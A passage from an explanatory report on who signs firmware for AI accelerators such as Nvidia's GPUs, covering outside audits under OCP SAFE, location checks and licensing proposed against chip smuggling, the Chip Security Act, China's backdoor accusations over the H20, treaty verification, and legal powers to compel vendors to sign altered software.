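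An outsider would need Nvidia's source code and contracts to check the proofs by rerunning the prover, then compile the code and compare the result with the firmware that Nvidia ships. Nvidia has published neither the code nor the contracts for its GPU security firmware, so customers mostly rely on its assurance that the proofs exist. Xu says he can tell auditors who ask that they don't need to read the code line by line for memory errors. That is reasonable advice for finding accidental errors, but anyone looking for a deliberately hidden function would still have to read both the code and the contracts, because Nvidia writes both and a prover will accept a hidden function that matches its contract.

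### Outside review under SAFE

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, runs a programme in which independent firms read a vendor's source code. Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023), usually shortened to SAFE, sets out the process:

1. The vendor chooses a reviewer from an approved list, and they agree on the scope.
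2. The reviewer studies the design and reads the source code of the boot ROM and the updatable firmware. Wider scopes add the boundaries between protected components, and then resistance to physical attack.
3. The vendor fixes the problems, and the reviewer checks the fixes.
4. The reviewer writes a detailed private report and a short signed one. The short report lists vulnerabilities with severity scores and identifies the exact firmware by its hash.
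5. The vendor decides whether to publish the short report. It cannot claim SAFE endorsement for that firmware without doing so.

The hash makes SAFE useful to a verifier, who could in principle accept a chip only if its firmware matches a reviewed release. In *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, Bryankel (2023) of Microsoft claims that SAFE combined with attestation "removes trust in a single entity". That is an overstatement if the vendor can withhold an unfavourable report. The vendor may also delay publication of a finding, typically for up to 90 days, while it prepares a fix. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) explain in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* that SAFE has no pass mark. A published report shows that a review took place and what remained unfixed, so a verifier has to read it and decide whether the firmware is good enough. According to Semiconductor Engineering's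 *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, the project added security requirements for particular kinds of device in January 2026.

A rival government might also doubt the reviewers. The Open Compute Project named three at an early stage, Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, all American or British. The framework bars reviewers that an audited company controls and those affiliated with firms that sell vulnerabilities, but it has no comparable rule about governments.

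AMD was among the first vendors to prototype a published short report, for its MI300X accelerators, according to Bryankel. The Open Compute Project named AMD, Intel and the memory maker SK Hynix as early participants, but not Nvidia. It is unclear whether any Nvidia accelerator has had a published review since.

SAFE is also relevant to the argument from repair speed, because a reviewer who already knows the code can concentrate on what has changed. In *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, IOActive estimates that later releases will take 75–90% less code-review effort than the first. That is a sales estimate, but if it is roughly right, outside review need not delay urgent fixes by much. According to the same page, Microsoft has since October 2025 required a SAFE audit at least every 12 months from most companies that want its signature on their start-up software for PCs and servers. No one is in a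 position to impose a similar condition on Nvidia, because it signs its own code.

### What Nouveau's developers lost

Sole signing has already hindered developers who were not attacking anything. Volunteers started Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia graphics cards, without Nvidia's documentation, by studying the company's own driver. On older cards, they could write their own firmware for the chip's small controllers. Nvidia's second-generation Maxwell cards, on sale from 2014, would not run unsigned firmware for several functions, including power management, so Nouveau's developers could no longer use their own firmware for those functions.

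Nouveau's developers had to wait for Nvidia to release signed files. In 2016 it released enough for 3D graphics to work, but not the firmware Nouveau needed to control clock speeds. Most of these cards therefore stayed at their low startup speed, and Nouveau remained far slower than Nvidia's own driver.

In May 2022, Nvidia published the source code of the kernel part of its Linux driver for Turing and later chips. It also lets others redistribute the signed firmware for the GSP, the processor that manages clock speeds on those chips. Nouveau gained support for this firmware in Linux 6.7, released in January 2024, which let it run newer cards at much higher speeds. Cards from the generations just before Turing did not benefit because they have no GSP.

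The firmware itself is still closed. When a user asked on Nvidia's developer forum what custom firmware could do, the answer in *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads* was "All firmware that runs on the GPU must be NVIDIA-authored."

### Decisions by the vendor itself

The safeguards above protect the signing key against thieves and the firmware against mistakes, but they leave the vendor's own decisions unchecked. Suppose Nvidia's managers decided, willingly or under orders, to release firmware that left something out of a chip's reports. The hardware module would sign it, because authorised employees had made the request. Engineers could write a contract that permitted the omission, and the proof would succeed. A SAFE reviewer might notice the change, but only if Nvidia submitted that release, and chips would run unreviewed firmware too.

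Vendors already make decisions that customers might not choose. Nvidia decided on its own to end support for downgrading its Hopper boards. It also sold gaming cards that limited how fast they could mine cryptocurrency, and hackers later offered to remove the limit for money, according to TechPowerUp. These restrictions show that a vendor's interests can differ from those of the people who use its chips, though both were public and so are not evidence of secret abuse.

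Nvidia answers in its blog post that it supports software tools and patches that work "with the user's knowledge and consent". Operators who run their own servers consent in the sense that they install each update themselves, but they cannot know what they are agreeing to if they cannot examine the firmware. Nvidia could narrow this gap in knowledge while remaining the sole signer by publishing a SAFE report for every release. A foreign verifier could then reject any firmware without one.

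## The case for government direction of the vendor's key

A company that can replace the firmware on chips it has already sold could also use those chips to help enforce the law. Some members of Congress and some AI policy researchers want the US government to use that ability against smuggling. Nvidia would keep its signing key, but the government would tell it what the chips must do. One proposal would have chips help verify their location, and a stricter one would make them slow down or stop without a current licence.

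### Smuggling and the limits of inspection

US restrictions on selling Nvidia's most advanced chips to China began in August 2022, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how smugglers evade these restrictions. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in the article that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China. A shipment can contain anywhere from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export rules, has very limited resources for tracing these shipments.

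In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chips reaching China illegally. On 3 December 2026 he conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had taken some there (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). He placed the problem "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, after some attempts to inspect shipments were obstructed, though Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Physical inspections depend on someone granting access, whereas a chip that can be queried over a network could be checked every day at little cost.

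### Location checking

In the method that Grunewald describes, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place tests the chip:

1. The server picks a fresh random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer. It checks the signature, and also the certificate that ties the key to a particular chip.
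4. The server works out the greatest distance that the signal could have covered in the time.

If *T* is the measured time, *s* is the shortest time in which the chip could produce a signature, and *c* is the speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond), then the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ *c*(*T* − *s*) / 2

where the division by two accounts for the return journey.

Suppose an operator declares that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark server in Singapore receives the chip's reply in 10 ms. Even if signing took no time, the chip would be within 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the mainland is farther, so the chip cannot be in either. If signing is known to take at least 6 ms, the limit shrinks to 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km.

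Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and cables take detours, so a chip usually looks farther away than it is. Congestion can make even a chip in a permitted location fail the test. Relaying the challenge through a computer in Johor would not help a smuggler, because the relay cannot sign for the chip and passing the message on takes time. But if the smuggler made the chip sign in 2 ms when the server assumes 6 ms, the chip would appear up to 600 km closer.

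Using several landmarks narrows the area. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

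The result also depends on Nvidia certifying keys honestly, because a computer in Johor with a falsely certified key could respond in place of hardware that was somewhere else.

### Offline licensing

Location checking tells a government that a chip has moved, but the chip goes on working. Offline licensing would make continued use depend on permission. Congress has no bill before it that specifies a design, but one built from the signatures and security processors that chips already have could work like this:

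1. The chip produces a fresh random number and gives it to the operator, along with the chip's identity.
2. The operator sends both to a licensing office, which could belong to the government or to Nvidia acting on its instructions.
3. If the office approves, it signs a licence that names the chip, repeats the random number and grants an amount of use, say 720 hours.
4. The operator delivers the licence to the chip. A site without a network connection can bring it in on a memory stick, hence "offline".
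5. The security processor checks the licence against a public key that it already holds, then adds 720 hours to the chip's allowance.
6. Firmware counts the hours down. At zero it lowers the chip's speed or refuses further work until the next licence arrives.

The chip's identity stops an operator from using one licence on a thousand chips, and the random number stops the operator from using it twice. The allowance is in hours of operation because a chip cannot trust the date that its host computer supplies. (A licence could also name a minimum firmware version, which would force operators to update.)

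The weak point is the storage of the chip's remaining licensed hours while the power is off. If they are in ordinary flash memory, an operator can copy the memory on the first day, run the chip for a month, and restore the copy. This resets the allowance to 720 hours, so the operator can reuse one licence indefinitely. Fuses would prevent this, but a chip has few of them. The designer could instead have the chip lose its allowance at every power-off and require a new licence at each start. This needs no protected storage, but the chip would sit idle after each restart until a licence came.

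### What an update can add

An H100 already has most of what a simple location check needs, because a landmark could send its challenge as the nonce for an attestation report and time the reply. Transformer reported a successful demonstration of the method on H100s using servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already inside the processors.

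New firmware could still improve the location check by making the chip's signing time short and steady, since each millisecond of uncertainty about that time adds 150 km of uncertainty about the chip's distance. IAPS estimated that a firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that a full rollout could take as little as six months, though any chip without a suitable key would need replacing. The check would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. These costs are small compared with the value of the smuggling it would target. The Financial Times found that smugglers had moved $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China in three months.

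Licensing is harder to add to chips already sold. Nvidia's firmware controls clock speeds, so Nvidia could probably add a licence check through an update. But operators install the updates, and a smuggler would not install this one. Rollback protection normally wouldn't stop the chip from running its old firmware. On existing chips, a licence check would therefore bind only operators who wanted the new firmware for some other reason, such as a security fix. Operators could also refuse a location check, but a chip that stops responding at least draws attention.

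Nvidia could ship future chips with the licence check in place and fuses that block earlier firmware. To withstand a determined owner, the check would probably also need new hardware, including protected storage for the allowance and a circuit that keeps the main processor off until the security processor allows it to start. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, according to Transformer.

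### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representatives from both parties, including Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and John Moolenaar, introduced a matching bill in the House. The act would give the government 180 days after enactment to put location checks into effect. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House also called for the government to explore location verification. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider requirements they called "burdensome". They wanted a review of technical feasibility first.

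The association objected again in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The committee passed the bill that month anyway. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill's main provisions are location verification, a duty on chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion, and a Commerce Department study of further safeguards.

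*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so it could carry out the law without asking Nvidia to sign anything. It would have a year to act and would have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, which seems to favour existing features over new hardware. The requirement applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it appears not to cover a chip that is already in a foreign data centre and stays there without changing hands.

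Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also criticises the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. This is a fair criticism of the audits and a reason to favour automatic checks.

Hearsay from November 2026 suggests that firmware could carry out the bill's measures. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account from MIT Technology Review, including the reaction he remembered: "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster is a sponsor of the bill, he said Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm the story. Still, the demonstration on H100s makes his account easy to believe.

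By then the bill's best chance was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the version passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. In November senators were considering adding three chip-security bills to the defence bill, including the Chip Security Act. Pressure grew after news reports about Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him later that month. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that Cotton responded by urging Congress to pass the Act, and that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House, wanted "ironclad" limits on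 chips in the defence bill. It also reports President Trump's claim that the board would not have reinstated Huang without pressure from him. If Trump is right, a US president can influence the company that holds the signing key without any new law.

The Act was still pending when Huang's Senate hearing took place on 3 December. That day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, as estimating up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress would pass. The chance for any particular bill could be lower.

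Foster plans to go further with a bill for 2027, the news site Infobae reports. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. He has not published the bill's text. A check at every connection might work online, unlike the offline system described above, and a site that never connected might avoid it.

### Fleet Intelligence

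On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first appearance before Congress that week, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 to let customers monitor their chips' performance, and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, the Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced American chips to Chinese buyers alone.

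Fleet Intelligence does not involve a change to the chip's security firmware. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source agent, meaning a small program that runs in the background on the customer's server. The agent reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* speaks of a "hardware installation", which is misleading if TecnoAndroid's description is right. The difference matters for what each approach can enforce:

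| | Fleet Intelligence agent | New security-processor firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the server | Inside the GPU |
| Does the chip require Nvidia's signature? | No | Yes |
| Can the operator alter it? | Yes | No, the chip would reject it |
| Effect on firmware measurements | None | New hashes |
| Could it stop the chip? | No, it only reads data | Yes, if Nvidia wrote it to |

An operator with full control of the server can switch off the agent or edit what it sends, but cannot forge a report that the chip has signed. The tool includes such attestation on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. TecnoAndroid lists Hopper as compatible with the tool but does not list attestation for it, so on those older chips the tool may rely on data that the operator could falsify.

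Attestation proves which chip replied but doesn't prove where the chip was. Nvidia has told Reuters that the tool can show which country a chip is in, but has not said how it will verify locations for audits. If the tool infers the country from an internet address, an operator could defeat it by routing traffic through another country. A timed challenge would be much harder to evade.

Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar found no announced penalties. The requirement covers only neoclouds, so it would apply to a company like Megaspeed but not to a shell distributor that resells chips before anyone plugs them in.

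In the same announcement, Nvidia also committed to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide, and appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to both Huang and the board. It expressed confidence in Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to "countries of concern". Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that this was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. None of the commitments gives the government a say in what Nvidia signs.

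### Would foreign buyers leave?

Opponents of the Act fear that tracked chips would drive foreign customers to other suppliers. Chinese authorities had already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and other governments might also start to see American hardware as a means of surveillance. Huawei could then win those orders, and the United States would lose the sales and the ability to check anything.

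Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, argues that the Act would protect American industry and jobs. The lack of good substitutes also helps the sponsors' case. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer in 2025 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were still far better than anything China could make. Nvidia also has little left to lose in China, where its revenue from data-centre chips is near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The fear of losing customers is more reasonable for buyers in Southeast Asia or the Gulf, and will become more reasonable if Chinese chips improve. Some of those buyers might willingly accept a location check if it made an export licence easier to get.

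### Would attackers gain a target?

Nvidia's warning about kill switches and hackers mostly doesn't apply to location checking. Transformer points out that the Act and timed challenges don't require a kill switch or a backdoor, and that the challenge doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing. A database of where thousands of GPUs are would interest foreign intelligence services, but Fleet Intelligence is already compiling one.

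The objection is stronger against licensing. A thief with the licensing key could keep smuggled chips running, but could not turn off anyone else's with the key alone. To do that, an attacker could attack the licensing office. With 720-hour licences, a 30-day outage would stop every chip that runs around the clock. Year-long licences would make an outage far less dangerous, but would let a smuggled chip run for up to a year. Licensing would also put new code in one of the most privileged parts of the chip, where a mistake could be serious.

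### Would the controls stay within their purpose?

The government could later use a tool for catching smugglers for other purposes, such as pressuring an ally in a trade dispute or finding out what customers do with their chips. The Act's supporters can answer that its text concerns illegal diversion, and that it would let the government learn where a chip is but not switch it off. The Act also doesn't require Nvidia to collect anything about a customer's work.

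Recent events suggest that these limits may not last. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Compliance depends on who uses a chip, which a location check cannot show, so regulators have a reason to ask for more data. The Act would also commission a study of further safeguards. Foster announced his plan to make chips depend on licences before Congress had passed the law to track them.

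Policy can also loosen. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that location checks make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. The Commerce Department has since approved hundreds of thousands of sales. A foreign buyer would have to plan for changes in either direction over the life of the chip. If Nvidia had already built a licence check into the firmware, a later administration could change the terms without Nvidia signing new firmware, by telling the licensing office to refuse renewals.

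## The case against relying on a rival state's vendor

A foreign government could read the American proposals for location checks and licences as a list of firmware changes that Washington might one day have Nvidia sign. The same signing key could also approve firmware that makes a chip's reports false. The objection is that a state cannot treat a report as evidence if its rival can order changes to the chip that produces it. China's government publicly raised a version of this worry in the summer of 2025.

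### The H20 summons

The H20 is a less capable chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within US export limits. On 31 July 2025, soon after the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on the chip's sale, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the CAC's statement in English. The CAC alleged that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It also said that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". It ordered Nvidia to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting material.

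The statement named no vulnerability, no expert and no test. Its claim about lawmakers was accurate, since the Chip Security Act was already before Congress, but a bill that would require a feature is not evidence that an existing chip has it. The maturity of chip-location technology does not imply that it is hidden in the H20 either. CPO Magazine noted that no public evidence yet supported the accusation, which Nvidia denied. *NVIDIAs H20 Chips and China* (2025), from the Indian military think tank CLAWS, adds that little is known about the exchanges between Nvidia and the regulator.

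Chinese state media then took up the story. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a commentary on its WeChat account asking how it could trust Nvidia and requesting "convincing proof of security" (Jiang, 2025). Many outlets reported this as a *People's Daily* commentary, but China Media Project found that it had appeared only on WeChat, in a chatty style meant to spread online, so it was weaker evidence of the leadership's view than most reports suggested. On 10 August, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster claimed that Nvidia's chips could perform a "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media*.

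Under Chinese law a summons is usually not a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the largest likely fine for Nvidia at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The CAC opened one into the American memory maker Micron in March 2023 and failed it that May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips. The CAC had not opened a review of Nvidia at the time of the summons.

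Other restrictions followed anyway. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A Reuters report in the Jakarta Post, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025), cited two unnamed sources as saying that new data centres with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

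China has not shut Nvidia out completely. The first H200s, a more powerful model, arrived there in August 2026 under case-by-case import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to about 100,000 under their US licences, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. By November Nvidia was selling only small amounts of H200s to China, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026).

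It is hard to tell how much of this is distrust and how much is industrial policy. The August notices fit a security concern, because they were strictest where a hidden function would do the most harm. The rule for state-funded data centres looks more like help for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, because it covers all foreign AI chips, including those from companies the CAC had not accused of anything. But even if China wanted to protect its chipmakers, it could still be right that it cannot check Nvidia's firmware.

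### What a treaty adds

An ordinary buyer of a foreign chip worries mainly about spying and shutdown. Under a treaty, the buyer may also have to rely on the chip's reports as evidence of the rival's conduct. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. If the United States is the Prover and an American vendor signs the firmware for the chips in its data centres, the US government has authority over the company whose chips are supposed to reveal US violations.

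A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that honest chips would catch a violation 99% of the time and would never accuse a state that complied. A clean report is then 100 times as likely from a complying state as from a cheating one. Now let *f* be the chance that a cheating state gets its vendor to falsify the report successfully. The probability of a clean report despite a violation rises from 0.01 to

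*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*)

and the report loses weight quickly:

| Chance of successful falsification (*f*) | How many times likelier a clean report is from a complying state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1% | about 50 |
| 10% | about 9 |
| 50% | about 2 |

The report can lose most of its value even if the verifier thinks falsification is unlikely. Because *f* describes what happens once a state has already decided to cheat, Nvidia's good conduct in normal years is weak evidence about it. A government willing to break a treaty is presumably also willing to pressure a company. How large *f* can be depends partly on whether the chip's measurements would reveal altered firmware.

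Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI, and that a treaty may have to cover even those uses. Foreign-signed firmware would then be a problem for the host as well, because it would run next to state secrets. In their scheme, states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and set up a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They think this could make it possible to verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years of serious effort. Somebody would still have to sign the verification hardware's firmware, but states could design the hardware together and keep it simple enough to inspect.

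Nuclear arms control faced the same difficulty with instruments for examining warheads. The host needs to know that the instrument won't reveal the weapon's design, and the inspector needs to know that its readings are true. The UK and Norway began jointly developing such an instrument in 2007. A common approach is to build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. This works less well for an accelerator, because an inspector who dismantles a chip today can't learn what firmware its vendor will sign next year.

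### The same objection to Huawei

The argument does not depend on the vendor being American. A US verifier who received reports from Huawei's Ascend chips in China would have to consider whether Beijing could order Huawei to change them. A treaty that covered data centres in both countries would probably involve all three of these cases:

| Chips | Location | State receiving the reports | Main worry |
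|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | China | Washington has Nvidia hide an American violation |
| Nvidia | China | United States | China, as host, fears spying, shutdown or a false accusation |
| Huawei | China | United States | Beijing has Huawei hide a Chinese violation |

The United States has already accepted this reasoning for other equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee concluded that Huawei could not be trusted to be free of foreign state influence. The committee complained that the company had not supplied enough evidence to settle the concern, but its public report did not demonstrate a backdoor. China's regulator and state media made much the same complaint about Nvidia in 2025. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei's telecoms equipment. An administration that asked the Senate to approve a treaty relying on Huawei's firmware signature would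 have to explain why the company's chips deserve more trust than its telecoms equipment.

Britain tried inspecting Huawei's products. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff examined the products, including their source code, overseen by a board that British officials chaired. In 2019 the board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks, partly because the centre had trouble confirming that the source code it had read was the code used to build the software in British networks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the defects it found to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state, but this was enough to prevent a reviewer with unusual access from vouching for the product.

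### Apple and the FBI

The objection assumes that a government can make a vendor sign something. The best public test of that assumption involved a phone. On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge in California, ordered Apple to help the FBI get into an iPhone 5C that had belonged to the employer of one of the San Bernardino attackers. An iPhone, like an accelerator, accepts system software only with its maker's signature, so the FBI could not simply write its own. The order required Apple's help with three things:

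- preventing the phone from erasing its data after too many wrong passcodes
- letting the FBI enter passcodes electronically
- removing the delays that the software added between guesses

In its order, the court suggested that Apple provide a signed, altered version of its software that would run only on that phone, identified by its serial codes, and would load into memory without changing the system in storage.

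Apple refused, although it estimated that six to ten employees could do the work in two to four weeks. It mainly argued that the All Writs Act of 1789, the government's legal basis, didn't give courts the power to make a company create software that weakened its own product. It also argued that code is speech, which the government cannot compel. Prosecutors replied that the burden was reasonable and the software was for a single phone. In a footnote, they raised the possibility of having Apple hand over its source code and signing key so that the FBI could do the work instead.

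No court settled the argument. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had shown it another possible way in. A week later it reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help, and the judge withdrew the order. In New York another magistrate judge, James Orenstein, had refused a related request in a drug case on 29 February, but his decision did not bind other courts.

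Critics of American vendors can point out that a judge ordered Apple to provide the signature, and that the obstacle was the company's willingness to fight. Defenders can answer that Apple fought in open court and signed nothing. Both points are accurate, but the case may be a poor guide to how a government would act on national security. The FBI wanted evidence for a criminal investigation and could accept publicity. A government that wanted to falsify treaty reports would need secrecy, and would probably approach a company's executives before it approached a judge.

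### Powers on paper

Several countries have laws that could support such an order, though legislators wrote none of them with accelerator firmware in mind:

| Country | Law | What officials or courts can require | Important limit or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | All Writs Act (1789) | Reasonable help in carrying out a court's lawful orders | No appeals court has decided whether this includes writing and signing altered software |
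| United Kingdom | Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | Telecoms operators must maintain technical capabilities, which can include removing encryption they applied | A judicial commissioner must approve, and a chip designer may not count as an operator |
| Australia | Assistance and Access Act (2018) | A wide range of technology companies, including equipment makers, must give technical help or build new capabilities | Officials cannot demand a "systemic weakness" |
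| China | National Intelligence Law (2017) | Organisations and citizens must support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work | The duty is broad, and the law describes no independent court that a company could ask to block a request |

The Australian limit is narrow because the law defines a systemic weakness as one that affects a whole class of technology, and excludes one introduced selectively into a particular target's technology. Weakened firmware for one customer's chips might therefore be allowed. British and Australian law also restrict what a company may disclose about a notice it receives, and China's intelligence law requires those who assist intelligence work to protect the secrets they learn.

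Huawei has long denied that Chinese law obliges it to install backdoors, and has published a legal opinion supporting its position. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters less than whether a Chinese company could refuse the Party in practice. His point is strong, but it also makes the text of the National Intelligence Law weaker evidence than Huawei's critics often claim. Another Chinese rule, in force since September 2021, has a more definite effect. Vendors must report product flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, so the ministry may know about a flaw in Huawei's firmware before customers have a fix.

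Few orders under these powers are on record. The San Bernardino order is the clearest public example of a court telling a company to produce and sign altered system software, and the company never carried it out. In 2013 US courts made Lavabit, a small email service, surrender the secret keys that protected its traffic. The owner shut the service down, and an appeals court later upheld the contempt ruling against him. Those keys encrypted connections and did not sign firmware, but the case shows that a court can force a company to hand over its keys.

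In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, according to The Washington Post. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users and challenged the order. The order concerned stored data, not signed firmware, and the public learned of it through a leak. No comparable order to Huawei or Nvidia has become public.

The US government might be able to get Nvidia to sign firmware without a legal order. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that Nvidia needs a Commerce Department licence to sell H200s to China, and that the department decides case by case. An official could offer to approve a licence in return for a signature. There is no public evidence that anyone has made such a trade, but a foreign verifier couldn't rule it out by reading court records.

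### Stolen keys and a mistaken release

A vendor can also lose control of what its chips accept without a government's involvement. In 2023 attackers stole data from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of motherboards and laptops, and some of it appeared online. The security company Binarly reported that the leak contained firmware-signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys that affected 116.

Boot Guard is a form of secure boot in which the PC maker creates a signing key and burns a hash of its public half into fuses. Intel pointed out that these keys were not its own signing keys. That limits the damage to certain products, but it doesn't help their owners much, because the fuses cannot be reset to trust a different key. A chip with several vendor keys and fuses for revoking them, as in Caliptra, could recover from the loss of one.

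Nvidia confirmed on 1 March 2022 that an intruder had stolen employee credentials and proprietary information in February and had begun to leak it. Researchers found two code-signing certificates in the leaked material that had expired in 2014 and 2018. Windows could still load drivers signed with them because it made an exception for some older certificates, and attackers soon used them to sign malware. An expiry date therefore protects users only if the device that checks the signature enforces it. The certificates were for Windows software, and no public evidence indicates that the thieves obtained the keys for GPU firmware.

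A vendor's restriction can fail without any theft, as one of Nvidia's did in 2021. That February Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card, with a limiter that roughly halved the speed at which it could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A company spokesman said the limiter did not depend on the driver alone, because the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware performed a secure handshake. In March Nvidia released a test driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Nvidia then changed the limiter for cards shipped from mid-May and required a newer driver for them.

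This case is a warning for anyone who wants a vendor to enforce a rule through signed software. Nvidia designed the limit, had a commercial reason to keep it and controlled the release, but still shipped a way to remove it. Users noticed quickly because a faster card made them money. If a mistaken release dropped an item from an attestation report, perhaps nobody outside the vendor would be checking for the omission.

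### Motive and opportunity

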